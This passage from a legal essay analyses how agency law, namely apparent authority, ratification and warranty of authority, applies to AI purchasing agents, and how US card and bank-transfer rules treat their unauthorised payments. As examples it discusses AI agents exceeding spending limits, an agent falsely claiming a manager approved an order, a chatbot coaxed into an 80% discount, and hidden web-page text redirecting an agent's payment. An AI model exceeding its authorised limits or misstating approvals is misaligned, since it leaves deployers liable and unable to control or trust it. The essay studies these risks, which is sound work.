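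Most disputes would not force a court to choose between the tool view and the agency analogy. That would take a case in which the supplier knew about the limit, the wholesaler rejected the beans immediately, and the supplier sued for the price. The court would also have to base its decision on the software's lack of authority. If it ruled instead that the wholesaler had made a mistake, or had never offered to buy on those terms, the choice would remain open.

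If the supplier in that case had received four orders of $10,000, the court would also have to decide whether to interpret the limit according to intentions, a reasonable reading or permissions. Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, so a decision by one state's highest court would settle the matter only in that state. Amending section 9 of UETA to define when an electronic agent's act counts as its user's could settle it more widely, but each state would have to adopt the change.

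## Apparent authority: when outsiders can rely on an unauthorised act

The supplier's best argument for enforcing the $40,000 coffee order is that the wholesaler made its AI agent look authorised. The law recognises such apparent authority mostly for commercial reasons. According to Singapore Law Watch, if only actual authority counted, outsiders would have to make inquiries before they could safely deal with anyone's representative, and companies might have to produce formal resolutions.

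Section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement requires the outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority, and that belief must be traceable to the principal's manifestations (its words or conduct). Under section 3.03, these must come from the person whom the deal would bind. The wholesaler might have made such a manifestation by registering its software as a buyer on the supplier's ordering site. This could be so even if the wholesaler did not intend to give the software wide powers, because the test is how a reasonable supplier would understand the registration.

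### Why an agent cannot vouch for itself

The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.6 Apparent Agency* states that apparent agency can "never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". Otherwise, anyone could sell a stranger's house by claiming to represent the owner. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a bar manager who tells a distributor that she is authorised to buy new products. Her statement alone would not bind the bar, but the bar's decision to put her in charge of the menu might, if the distributor knew about it.

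English judges often call the same doctrine ostensible authority. In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a company's board let one director act as managing director although it had never appointed him to the post. He hired a firm of architects, and the company refused to pay them. The Court of Appeal held the company to the contract. By letting him run the business, the board had represented that he had a managing director's usual powers, and the architects had relied on that representation.

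In *Armagas Ltd v Mundogas SA ('The Ocean Frost')*, the House of Lords refused to extend the doctrine to an agent's own assurances. A manager had falsely told the buyers of a ship that his employer had approved an unusual three-year charter. The buyers knew he needed special approval, so his assurance did not bind the company. But in *First Energy v Hungarian International Bank* (1993), the Court of Appeal held a bank to a senior manager's offer of finance, even though the customer knew he could not approve it himself. His position gave him apparent authority to pass on the bank's decisions.

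The *First Energy* exception could matter a lot for AI agents, because businesses use them to relay decisions. Suppose the coffee supplier knows about the $10,000 limit, and the AI agent falsely writes that a manager has approved the order. If approvals have always come from the manager's email address, the supplier should be suspicious. But if the wholesaler has always let the agent report approvals, and every earlier report was true, the supplier has a good argument that it could rely on this one.

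The tool view is hard to reconcile with the rule against self-authorisation. The court in Hamm treated a chatbot's statements as the clinic's own. If everything an AI agent writes is the deployer's statement, then so is "I have authority to buy this", and the software can authorise itself to do anything. To keep the rule, a court would have to treat that message as the agent's, at least for this purpose.

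### What counts as the deployer's signal

Riedl and Desai list a job title, a business card, an email signature and a purchase order as signs of a human agent's authority. An AI agent can have most of these, but it matters who chose them. The wholesaler made the signal if it gave its software a purchasing address and a signature block, but not if the model signed itself "Head of Procurement" without being told to, at least until somebody at the wholesaler noticed and let the title stand.

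A role can also signal authority. In *Armagas*, Lord Keith described ostensible authority as arising when a principal puts someone in a position that outsiders generally regard as carrying it. People know roughly what a managing director can do, but they have no comparable understanding of chatbots. A customer can reasonably expect a shop's chatbot to explain the returns policy, and Air Canada had to pay damages when its chatbot got a fare rule wrong. It is much less clear whether a customer can expect a chatbot to set prices. A trading account with a credit line is a stronger signal, because suppliers normally open one only after dealing with the business itself.

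A business can also publish limits on its agents' authority. In *Overbrooke Estates Ltd v Glencombe Properties Ltd*, a 1974 English case summarised by the property information service isurv, an auction catalogue stated that the auctioneers had no authority to make any representation about the building. The buyer claimed that the auctioneers had misdescribed the council's slum clearance plans over the telephone. The judge held that the buyer could not rely on the auctioneers' apparent authority because it already had the catalogue. He also held that the statutory fairness test for clauses excluding liability did not apply, since a principal may publicly limit its agent's authority.

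Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that boilerplate disclaimers should not protect a business whose official chatbot speaks in its name. That is compatible with *Overbrooke*. Customers who see "This assistant cannot agree discounts" in the chat window learn of a particular limit. "AI can make mistakes" could apply to any answer, so it gives them little idea which ones to distrust. The buyer in *Overbrooke* was also a property company that had the catalogue, whereas a shopper may never scroll down to the small print.

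Sometimes the company has sent the supplier no signal, as when an employee connects a personal AI agent to the company's email and the agent starts placing orders in the company's name. Section 2.05 covers such cases through estoppel, which stops a person from denying an appearance they are responsible for. The company is liable if it intentionally or carelessly caused the supplier to believe the orders were the company's, or if it knew of that belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it. The supplier must also have justifiably changed its position to its detriment, for example by shipping the beans.

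Open Casebook stresses that estoppel is similar to apparent authority, and some legislatures have merged the two. Under South Dakota's statute, *Ostensible authority defined*, a principal can create ostensible authority through "want of ordinary care". This could apply to a deployer that carelessly left its software with access to a supplier's ordering system, but only if the carelessness led the supplier to believe the software had authority.

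Concealing its involvement does not help the deployer either. Under section 2.06, if the third party did not know the principal existed, the principal cannot rely on private limits that would have been ineffective had the third party known. By analogy, having its software buy anonymously would not free a wholesaler from the software's purchases.

Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. Under section 3.11, it ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorised. If the wholesaler forbids its software to buy coffee on Friday but leaves the login active and tells nobody outside the company, an ordinary coffee order on Saturday will probably bind the wholesaler. To prevent this, it must tell its suppliers or close the account as well as change the software's instructions.

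### When a bargain is too good

In February 2026, the owner of a small UK business asked on Reddit whether he had to honour an 80% discount from his website's chatbot. A customer had spent an hour talking the chatbot into larger discounts, and it had produced a coupon code. The checkout rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on a large order and typed the code into the order's comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. According to the news site dev.ua, the goods were worth £8,000, the chatbot first offered 25%, and the customer threatened to sue.

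The customer's claim looks weak. The chatbot's job was to help visitors use the site and to register orders, which gave little sign that it could cut prices. He also had good reasons to doubt the offer, including its size, the hour it took to get, and the rejected code. Hinojosa accepts that the customer's behaviour makes this case easier to decide, but would generally hold businesses to what their chatbots promise, because customers cannot tell which promises are authorised.

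A discount from a chatbot is not suspicious in itself. Fortune (2024) describes Nibble, a company that sells shops a bot that haggles with customers. Its founders recommend the bot for clearing stock and for expensive items, and say that even a small discount makes customers more likely to buy. A shopper who gets 10% off from such a bot has no reason to check whether the shop authorised it. As haggling bots become more common, it may become reasonable for shoppers to believe that larger discounts are authorised too, though they should probably still check an offer of 80% off new stock.

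Zack Giacomelli, a Canadian driver, had a better claim than the UK customer. Guessing Headlights' *BMW Dealership's AI Chatbot Offered a Customer $27,000 for His Car* reports that he was trading in a 2021 BMW when a text message offered him $27,162.79 for it. He assumed the sender was a dealership representative and bargained the offer up to $28,000. The dealership later said it had never authorised the offer, according to AI Catalog. But the dealership had put the chatbot in contact with customers, the price was plausible, and Giacomelli had only done what people normally do when selling a car. The dealership's best reply is probably that dealers inspect a used car before committing themselves, so a reasonable seller would treat a texted price as provisional.

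### When both sides use software

If the supplier also uses software to accept orders, there may be nobody to notice an odd price. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced the same problem of finding a state of mind behind an automated deal in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), although that case was about mistake rather than authority.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing offers on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords without updating the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. Offers on the exchange then became scarce. Quoine's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a fallback price when it had too little market data. The fallback was 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250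 times the market rate of about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,092 bitcoin.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew or should have known it. Nobody at B2C2 had been watching the trades, so the court examined the knowledge of Maxime Boonen, the director who had written almost all of its software. It could do this because the program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so its actions that night depended on choices Boonen had already made.

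The majority considered what Boonen knew from when he wrote the program until the trades. The later period matters because a programmer might discover a mistake and leave the program running to profit from it. The court asked whether Boonen had set the fallback price when he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to exploit that. It found that he had mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. B2C2 won on the contract claim.

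Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances of the trades. Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote, and he did not think people who use them accept the risk of such an obvious malfunction. He also asked, without deciding, whether Quoine could have had ostensible authority to sell bitcoin that one of the customers did not own.

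The majority's approach would be hard to apply to an AI agent, because no programmer decides in advance how it will respond to each order. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The knowledge of the people running the software should still count. If the supplier's manager learns on Friday that the wholesaler's AI agent ignores its limits, but leaves the supplier's own software offering the agent bulk discounts all weekend, the supplier should be no better off than if the manager had taken the order personally.

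Mance's test is more useful where nobody on the supplier's side knew anything. Apparent authority already depends on what is reasonable, so a court could ask what a competent sales clerk would have made of the order and the information that came with it. The supplier's actual belief could be its staff's general belief, formed when they opened the account, that orders placed through it were genuine. The test would also stop a supplier from avoiding awkward questions by having software read its mail.

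### Who pays when there is no apparent authority

Under section 6.10, a human buyer who lacks authority is liable to the supplier for breach of the warranty of authority, even if the buyer was honest. This has been English law since *Collen v Wright* (1857), in which a land agent signed a farm lease for an owner who had not authorised it. With human agents, the wholesaler must perform under apparent authority if its own conduct led the supplier to believe the buyer was authorised, while the buyer must pay under the warranty if that belief came only from the buyer's assurances.

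An AI agent cannot pay, but if the wholesaler that deployed it had to give the warranty instead, the wholesaler would owe the supplier's lost profit merely because the software had falsely claimed authority. That comes close to letting the agent give itself authority by claiming to have it.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that companies providing AI agents accept responsibility when their software acts outside its authorised scope. The supplier could then sue a company with money, and the wholesaler would still not be bound by a contract it had done nothing to invite. The provider also has more influence than either of them over whether the model stays within its limits. But it may not know what limits the wholesaler has set, and its promise would help the supplier only if outsiders could enforce it.

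### Proof of authority that software can check

The digital credentials that South and colleagues propose would let the supplier check the AI agent's authority before accepting the order, and so reduce the need to rely on apparent authority. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a mandate, signed by a human, that lists the businesses the AI agent may deal with, what it may do, which actions need fresh approval, whether it may delegate further, and when the mandate expires. Each request carries one mark showing that the agent is within its mandate and another if a human approved that specific action. The supplier's system would check the coffee order for the second mark and find it missing.

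Common standards do not yet let outsiders verify an AI agent's identity and authority. *AIP* (2026) notes that the two main protocols for AI agents, one for using tools and one for working with other agents, define how agents communicate but do not establish who they are. When one agent passes a task to another, nothing verifies the first agent's authority. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), business software platforms increasingly issue their own identifiers, each in its own format, so a supplier with many customers might have to read a dozen kinds.

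A genuine credential can also mislead. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, point out that an AI agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside its purpose, or after its deployer's authority has changed. Two simultaneous requests can also each pass a spending-limit check because both read the same balance. Blackburn and colleagues have a commercial interest in the problem, since they work for ChainIT, which offers a system that sets money aside before approving each payment, but their examples are realistic. Blycha and colleagues add that current protocols cannot show whether anyone validly granted the legal authority. For example, a junior employee might sign a technically valid mandate for purchases they had no power to approve.

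These credentials would probably change how courts apply apparent authority rather than replace the doctrine. A mandate is a manifestation by the deployer. A $10,000 limit in the mandate puts the supplier on notice, much as the auction catalogue did in *Overbrooke*. If somebody mistyped the limit as $50,000, the supplier can normally rely on that figure. Trusting appearances used to be justified because checking was too burdensome. Once a check takes a second and most of the trade performs it, a supplier that skips it will find it hard to show that its belief in the agent's authority was reasonable. Courts should be slower to find that belief unreasonable when the supplier is a small roaster that still takes orders by email.

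### The coffee order, with and without knowledge of the limit

Suppose first that the supplier knew nothing about the limit. The wholesaler had opened a trading account, given its software the login and paid for every earlier order, the largest of which was $9,000. An order for $40,000 is unusual, but the supplier had offered a bulk discount, and wholesalers often buy in bulk. The supplier reasonably believed the order was authorised, and that belief was traceable to the wholesaler, so on the agency view there is a contract. There is also a contract on the tool view, which doesn't depend on this history. The two views might differ over an order for $400,000, because a reasonable supplier would check with the wholesaler before accepting it.

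Now suppose that a former employee of the wholesaler had told the supplier about the limit. On the agency view, the supplier could not reasonably believe that the software had authority, so there is no contract unless the wholesaler later approves the order. The supplier's only realistic argument would be the one from *First Energy*, which would be available if the wholesaler normally sent managers' approvals through the software and the software had told the supplier that a manager approved the order.

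On the tool view, the wholesaler placed the order itself and needs another ground for escaping the contract, such as the law of mistake. *Quoine* makes that harder. The majority relied on *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats thinking they were old. A seller who knows that the buyer is wrong about the oats' age may stay silent, provided the buyer is not mistaken about what the seller is promising. The coffee order was equally clear about price and quantity. The wholesaler mistakenly assumed that its software would obey the limit, much as Quoine's customers assumed that the exchange would work properly.

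US contract law is somewhat more generous. It can release a party from a contract based on a mistaken basic assumption if the other side had reason to know of the mistake. But the wholesaler would also have to show that it did not bear the risk that its software would not follow instructions, and under the tool view it does bear that risk. A supplier that knew about the limit could therefore keep a $40,000 sale under the tool view but lose it under the agency view. But to win under the agency view, the wholesaler would have to prove what the supplier knew.

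## Ratification: when a deployer adopts what the agent did

A supplier that knew about the $10,000 limit can still enforce the coffee order if the wholesaler approves it afterwards. Suppose the AI agent orders the $40,000 of beans on a Monday and the warehouse takes delivery on Wednesday. By the following Tuesday, when a manager first sees the invoice, the warehouse has sold a quarter of the beans. Whether the wholesaler can still refuse the order depends mostly on what its people knew when they accepted and sold the beans.

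On the view that an AI agent is purely a tool, the wholesaler has nothing to ratify, because the order was the wholesaler's own from the start. Ratification matters if courts apply agency law to software by analogy.

### The Restatement's rules

Under section 4.01 of the Restatement, a principal can ratify by saying so, or by conduct that justifies a reasonable assumption of consent. An email telling the supplier "we'll keep the beans" would be enough. DeMott explains that in US and English law, ratification can take effect even if the principal tells neither the agent nor the third party. A manager's internal message calling the order a good deal could therefore bind the wholesaler, if the supplier obtained it. German law requires the principal to tell either the agent or the third party.

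Ratification is retroactive, so the wholesaler would have a contract dating from Monday. Under section 4.04, however, the principal must have existed when the agent acted. If a founder's AI agent signs an office lease for a company that is not yet registered, the company cannot ratify the lease later and needs a new one. Under section 2310 of the California Civil Code, ratification must generally take the form that the original authorisation would have needed. It would be odd if a warehouse clerk who had no power to approve a $40,000 purchase beforehand could ratify it by signing for the delivery.

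DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option, because the principal can watch the market before deciding while the third party may be turning away other customers. Section 4.05 limits this advantage by letting the third party withdraw before ratification, apparently even if it knew the agent lacked authority. In English law, withdrawal does not prevent ratification, because ratification takes effect from the time of the agent's act, but the principal must ratify within a reasonable time. In Germany, the third party can ask the principal to decide whether to ratify, and two weeks of silence count as a refusal. The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international contracts, let the third party set a reasonable deadline. They also let a third party that had no reason to know the agent lacked authority refuse to be bound, as long as it does so before ratification.

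AI agents could make this option more valuable. A business whose software had placed 300 unauthorised orders might wait to see which ones became profitable. Section 4.07 prevents it from adopting only the good parts of a single transaction, so the wholesaler could not keep the bulk price and cut the quantity, or keep the contract and disown false statements its software made to get it. But it does not prevent a business from adopting one supplier's contract and rejecting another's, so suppliers would have to rely on the time limits and their right to withdraw.

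### Acts not done in the principal's name

English law also requires the agent to have claimed to act for somebody. In *Keighley, Maxsted and Co v Durant* (1901), a corn merchant called Roberts had authority to buy wheat at a certain price for himself and Keighley, Maxsted jointly. He bought from Durant at a higher price and in his own name, though he privately meant the purchase to be joint. Keighley, Maxsted agreed to this the next day but later refused to take the wheat. The House of Lords held that the firm could not have ratified the purchase, because Roberts had never told Durant that he was buying for anyone else. Lord Shand distinguished an agency that can be proved from "an intention locked up in the mind of the contractor".

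The Third Restatement rejects this rule. Section 4.03 lets a principal ratify even if the third party did not know that a principal existed, and DeMott explains that the drafters thought the choice should be the principal's. The Second Restatement had taken the English position.

*Keighley* does not prevent ratification when an AI agent orders in its deployer's name, as most purchasing software presumably does. It matters if the software buys through an anonymous account or invents a customer. The software's log might then record that it was buying for the wholesaler, which would be better evidence of intent than Roberts's word. But the supplier cannot see the log, and Lord Macnaghten objected in *Keighley* that "undisclosed intentions" should not create civil obligations, as quoted in legalguide.ie's *Principal & Third Party*. Unlike Durant, who could have held Roberts to the contract, a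 supplier that sold to an invented customer would have nobody to enforce it against. This gives an English court a good reason to prefer the tool view in such cases.

### Can a deployer ratify what software did?

Section 4.01 defines ratification as the affirmance of "a prior act done by another", and section 4.03 requires that the actor "acted or purported to act as an agent". An AI agent cannot be a legal agent, so to find ratification a court would have to rely on the word "purported", which normally covers people who claim to be agents but are not.

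Two Ninth Circuit decisions about nuisance calls and texts show what ratification requires. In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), a program run by a marketing company, AC Referral, had sent unlawful texts advertising loans. The court treated the texts as AC Referral's acts. It held that the lenders who stood to gain could not have ratified them, because AC Referral had never heard of those lenders and had not claimed to represent them. In *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc* (2019), debt collectors had told borrowers that they were calling about loans owned by USA Funds. The court held that this was enough for a jury to find that the collectors had presented themselves as USA Funds' agents.

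An order that an AI agent sends in the wholesaler's name looks the same to a supplier as one from a human buyer. The test concerns how the actor presented itself, so applying it to software seems a small step. The counterargument is that drafters who regarded programs as "instrumentalities" must have meant a person who pretends to be an agent. Venable notes that US courts have not definitively ruled on the matter. Patel (2026), in *Law Of Agency And AI Agent*, thinks ratification could apply under Indian law where a user knowingly benefits from shares that an AI agent bought without permission. But Patel warns against relying on it too heavily, because nobody knows whether the transaction is binding until the user decides whether to ratify it.

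To get around the problem, Stern and Greenwood suggest that the company that provides an AI agent may itself be the customer's legal agent, in which case the customer could ratify the company's act. But ratification normally releases the agent from the principal's claims, so a wholesaler that adopted the order might lose its claim against the provider for exceeding the limit. Section 4.02 makes an exception for a principal that ratifies only to avoid a loss, and French and Belgian law let the principal expressly reserve its claims.

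If a court decided that nobody can ratify what software did, the wholesaler still could not keep the beans without paying. When the buyer lacked authority, the supplier has in effect made an offer, which the wholesaler can accept by knowingly selling the goods. The contract would then date from the acceptance. Where there is no contract, the law of restitution can require payment for the benefit. In *Hyde v. Larkin*, a nineteenth-century Missouri case, a company's president borrowed money without authority, used it to pay the workers, and assigned company assets to secure the loan. The court accepted that the company might have to repay the money, but held that the company had not ratified the assignment. The only directors who knew about the assignment were the president, who made it, and the treasurer, who received the assets and was acting for himself.

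### Unread logs

Ratification normally requires knowledge of the material facts. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". An AI agent may take thousands of actions a day and log each one without anyone reading the log. Under that instruction, a log entry on the deployer's server does not by itself mean that the deployer knows about an overstep.

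Section 4.06 is less protective because a principal can choose to ratify while aware that it lacks the facts. A court may infer that choice if the principal knew enough to lead a reasonable person to investigate. In one of the Restatement's examples, a principal knows that its agent bought a chandelier taken from an old building and approves the purchase without inspecting it. The principal takes the risk that the chandelier needs expensive rewiring.

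In *Henderson*, the court applied this rule to USA Funds, which could see daily, weekly and monthly reports on the debt collectors and sometimes reviewed their call notes. Its audits had found that collectors were calling numbers without the borrowers' consent, yet the same collectors kept working on its loans. The majority held that a jury could find that USA Funds either knew about the unlawful calls or was wilfully ignorant of them. It also thought the company might have arranged its debt collection to avoid finding out. Judge Bybee, dissenting, said that USA Funds had reported the problems it found and asked for corrections, and that the majority was imposing strict liability. According to Manatt's *Possibility of Vicarious Liability for Lenders in Ninth Circuit*, the court later amended the opinion but refused to rehear the case.

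Access to records was therefore only part of the case against USA Funds, and the audit findings made its silence look like a choice. Similarly, in *Kristensen*, the marketing firm that had hired AC Referral knew that it sent advertising texts, but the court held that such an ordinary activity was no reason to investigate. A wholesaler that knows only that its software buys coffee has no particular reason to read the logs. It has a reason if the warehouse manager reports four times the usual delivery, and selling the beans without looking would then be hard to distinguish from approving the order.

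### Whose knowledge counts

Section 5.03 seems to make the supplier's case easier, because it attributes to the principal what an agent knows, or has reason to know, if the information is material to the agent's duties. According to the American Law Institute, the court in *Dye v. Tamko* cited this rule in the dispute about terms printed on shingle packages. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) gives the example of an art collector whose agent sells a forgery as a Vermeer. If the agent knew about the forgery, the buyer can sue the collector for fraud, even though the collector believed the painting was genuine.

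*Hyde* explains why an agent's knowledge of its own unauthorised act cannot count as the principal's. If it did, a third party would only have to show that the agent did the act and the principal never repudiated it, so every unauthorised act would be close to ratification as soon as it happened. By analogy, a supplier cannot establish that the wholesaler knew the AI agent had exceeded its limit by arguing that the agent "knew".

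That objection does not apply to what other people at the wholesaler know. If an accounts clerk whose job includes checking purchases against the limit sees the invoice, section 5.03 may attribute that knowledge to the company. Many businesses also use a second program to monitor the agent. Treating everything the monitor detects as the company's knowledge would leave careful deployers worse off than those with no monitoring. A fairer rule would depend on whether an alert reached a human who could have acted on it.

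Deployers could exploit that rule by making sure no alert reached anyone. DeMott justifies imputation partly because agents may keep quiet when they think their principals would rather not know. Software has no such motive, but its deployer can switch off the notifications. English marine insurance cases call it "blind-eye knowledge" when someone suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it. A wholesaler that switched off alerts the morning after an overspend would probably fit that description, but one that did so because 900 arrived every day would not.

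### Silence and automatic approval

DeMott explains that a principal's silence does not ordinarily amount to consent, even if the principal knows all the facts. Silence can amount to consent if past dealings would lead the third party to take a failure to object as approval. South African courts are stricter and find ratification only if the principal's conduct has no other reasonable interpretation.

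Under section 4.08, a silent principal may also be liable through estoppel if it appears to have ratified and a third party reasonably relies on that appearance to its detriment. In the English case *Worboys v Carter and another*, reported in Estates Gazette, a land agent had agreed to transfer a farm tenancy that the tenant never really wanted to give up. The tenant failed to make this clear, and the man expecting to take over sold his own farm. The trial judge decided against the tenant.

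Some deployers configure their systems to approve everything. If a manager chooses this setting before the AI agent acts, it is better understood as a grant of actual authority, because ratification concerns acts already done. Approval after the event has to be more specific than authority given in advance, and DeMott regards open-ended consent as ineffective if it does not identify the conduct. In *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case, a lawyer settled a client's injury claim without permission and stole the $25,000. The client accepted the same sum from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The court would not treat this as clear approval of the settlement, because the client had signed nothing stating that it was.

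A program that marks each purchase "approved" a second after making it has probably not ratified anything on the deployer's behalf. A manager who clicks "approve all" on a list of 200 purchases would have a weaker argument against ratification, because the list identifies the transactions and the manager chose not to read it.

### The beans in the warehouse

In the Arkansas Supreme Court case *Martin v. Hickman* (1897), Martin sent Clary to offer Hickman $75 and the release of a debt for his interest in a house. Hickman said Clary had also promised Martin would pay a $147 note. Martin took the house and sold it, and heard about the promise about eighteen months later. The court held that he had not ratified the promise, because he could no longer return the house when he learned of it.

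On that reasoning, the wholesaler did not ratify the order by selling a quarter of the beans before the manager saw the invoice. The rest are still in the warehouse, and what the wholesaler does with them now will affect whether it ratifies the order. The manager should tell the supplier at once that the wholesaler does not accept the order, stop selling the beans and hold them for collection. If the accounts system has already paid the invoice, the manager should ask for the money back, though separate rules govern reversing a payment. These steps will not help if the supplier can rely on apparent authority, because the contract is then already binding.

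The wholesaler should also offer to pay for the beans it sold. They cost $10,000 at the order price, but the supplier could fairly ask for its ordinary price, since the wholesaler is refusing the bulk purchase that earned the discount. The offer should say that the payment is for beans the wholesaler has used and is not made under the order, to reduce the risk that a court treats it as ratification. In *Majeed v. Weiss*, a case from colonial Ceylon, a buyer repudiated a purchase that his agent had made without authority, but later dealt with some of the goods and accounted to the seller for them at the contract price. The court held that he had ratified the contract.

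If the manager knew on Wednesday about the order and the limit, and let the warehouse start selling, the wholesaler has almost certainly ratified the whole purchase. It could not return the unsold beans and pay only for what it had sold. This may be true even if the manager had not read all the terms. In *Froug, Smulian & Co. v. Outcault Advertising Company* (1914), a business knew its agent had signed a contract but did not know everything in it. The business took some of the benefits, and the Arkansas Supreme Court held it to the whole contract.

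### Repeated acceptance

Suppose instead that the wholesaler keeps the beans and says nothing, and the AI agent goes on to place orders for $15,000, $22,000 and $30,000, which the wholesaler also pays for. Ratification approves only the past orders, but a pattern of approval can create authority for future ones. DeMott cites comments to sections 2.02 and 3.03 of the Restatement to explain how. A human buyer whose managers knew about similar purchases and did not object could reasonably conclude that the managers no longer cared about the limit, and would then have actual authority for the next purchase. A supplier that saw the same pattern could reasonably believe that such orders were authorised, which creates apparent authority.

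Automatic payment affects actual and apparent authority differently. Actual authority would grow only if managers knew about the earlier orders over the limit, but apparent authority depends on what the supplier can see, which is only that every invoice gets paid. A wholesaler with automatic payments could therefore lose the protection of its limit before anyone there noticed a breach. To get it back, the wholesaler would have to tell the supplier that it paid the earlier invoices as exceptions and that any order above $10,000 needs confirmation from a named person.

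## Unauthorised purchases and payments

If the coffee wholesaler's accounts system has already paid for the beans, getting the money back may depend on payment law as well as contract law. Payment law matters even more to consumers, who would usually rather ask their bank for a refund than sue a seller. Suppose a shopper tells an AI agent to book a flight for under $200, but it buys a non-refundable ticket for $480. The shopper tells the bank that nobody authorised the purchase. In the US, the result depends partly on whether the agent paid by credit or debit card.

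### Credit cards

In the US, the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z cap a cardholder's loss from unauthorised credit card use at $50. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* defines use as unauthorised if a person other than the cardholder uses the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit from it. If someone without authority orders goods online with only the details printed on the card, the cardholder owes nothing.

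The commentary leaves the question of authority to state or other applicable law, so apparent authority, which depends on what outsiders could reasonably believe, also helps determine who pays for a disputed charge. Under the commentary, a cardholder who lends the card to a relative or co-worker is liable if that person overspends, until the cardholder tells the issuer that the person may no longer use it. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH* (1991), a pilot used a company's card to buy fuel for charter flights, though the company had allowed him to buy fuel only for other flights. A federal appeals court held that he had apparent authority.

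Paying for unauthorised purchases can also create apparent authority. In *DBI Architects, P.C. v. American Express Travel-Related Services Co., Inc.* (2004), an accounting manager had American Express add her to her employer's account without the firm's knowledge. She charged $133,254.79 of personal items and paid the bills with the firm's cheques. The firm received ten monthly statements that listed her purchases. The federal appeals court in Washington held that failing to read the statements did not alone give her apparent authority, because Congress had put the risk of fraud mainly on card issuers. But the court also held that by repeatedly paying the charges after receiving notice of them, the firm had at some point led American Express to believe that she could use the card.

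The court treated a cardholder whose bank pays the bill automatically each month as a different case. A shopper with automatic payments may therefore keep the $50 cap while an AI agent overspends. The coffee wholesaler's automatic payments, however, could give its supplier good reason to trust the software.

### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. According to the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiates it "without actual authority" and the consumer receives no benefit. This definition looks more generous to consumers than the credit card rule, because a bank cannot defeat the claim by showing apparent authority.

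But the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" the access device (a card, code or other means of access to the account). The exclusion lasts until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. If a relative or co-worker who was given the card spends more than the consumer allowed, the consumer is "fully liable" under the commentary.

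For transfers that do count as unauthorised, eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits the consumer's losses according to how quickly they report the problem. Someone who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning it is missing can lose at most $50. After that the limit is $500, and a consumer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose everything taken after the 60 days. Carelessness does not raise these limits, even if the consumer wrote the PIN on the card.

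America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser* describes the limits on cardholders' liability as much more expansive than those for bank transfers. That is fair for stolen cards, but the difference is much smaller when the consumer has handed the card over voluntarily. Under both sets of rules, a consumer can withdraw a trusted user's authority by telling the bank. Neither commentary deals with a consumer who tells the bank in advance that an AI agent may spend no more than $200.

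Regulation E does not protect the coffee wholesaler's bank account, because it covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The $50 cap on credit card liability does protect businesses, but an organisation can agree different terms with an issuer that supplies ten or more cards for its employees.

### Whether software is a "person"

Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. Under the main definition, a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. If only software was involved, the transfer does not meet that definition and the shopper bears the loss, as under the tool view. This is so even if the exclusion does not apply on the ground that no "person" received the card.

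The shopper would do better to argue that the developer initiated the payment. A developer is an organisation, and it had no actual authority to spend more than $200 of the shopper's money. This argument is plausible if the AI agent runs on the developer's servers, but weaker if it runs on the shopper's own computer. Applying hacking law to an agent that ran on the user's computer, the Ninth Circuit treated the user, not Perplexity, as the one visiting Amazon. Even if the argument succeeds, the bank can reply that the shopper gave the developer the card.

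### What counts as giving access

Under Regulation E, a shopper who types a card number or bank password into an AI agent has almost certainly furnished an access device, if the developer counts as the person receiving it. Visa and Mastercard have both announced schemes that give the agent a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that agent. These tokens are harder to classify, because the regulation's definition of an access device covers means of access that "may be used by the consumer", and the shopper cannot use the agent's token.

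If the token is not an access device, the exclusion does not apply. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, a consumer owes nothing for an unauthorised transfer made without an access device if they report it within 60 days after the bank sends the statement. The bank would argue that the card behind the token is the access device, and that the shopper furnished it by connecting the agent. This argument fits the purpose of the exclusion better, because the shopper chose whom to trust. But it requires a broad reading of "furnished", since the card details never reached the developer.

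A transfer is unauthorised if a person obtained the access device from the consumer by fraud or robbery, so a shopper who connects a fake shopping assistant is still protected. The outcome is less clear if hidden text on a web page makes a genuine AI agent send $480 to a stranger. The stranger had no authority and never received the card from the shopper, which favours a refund. But the bank could argue that the shopper's own software sent the money, and that this is like a fraudster persuading the shopper to send it.

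### Consent in the UK and the EU

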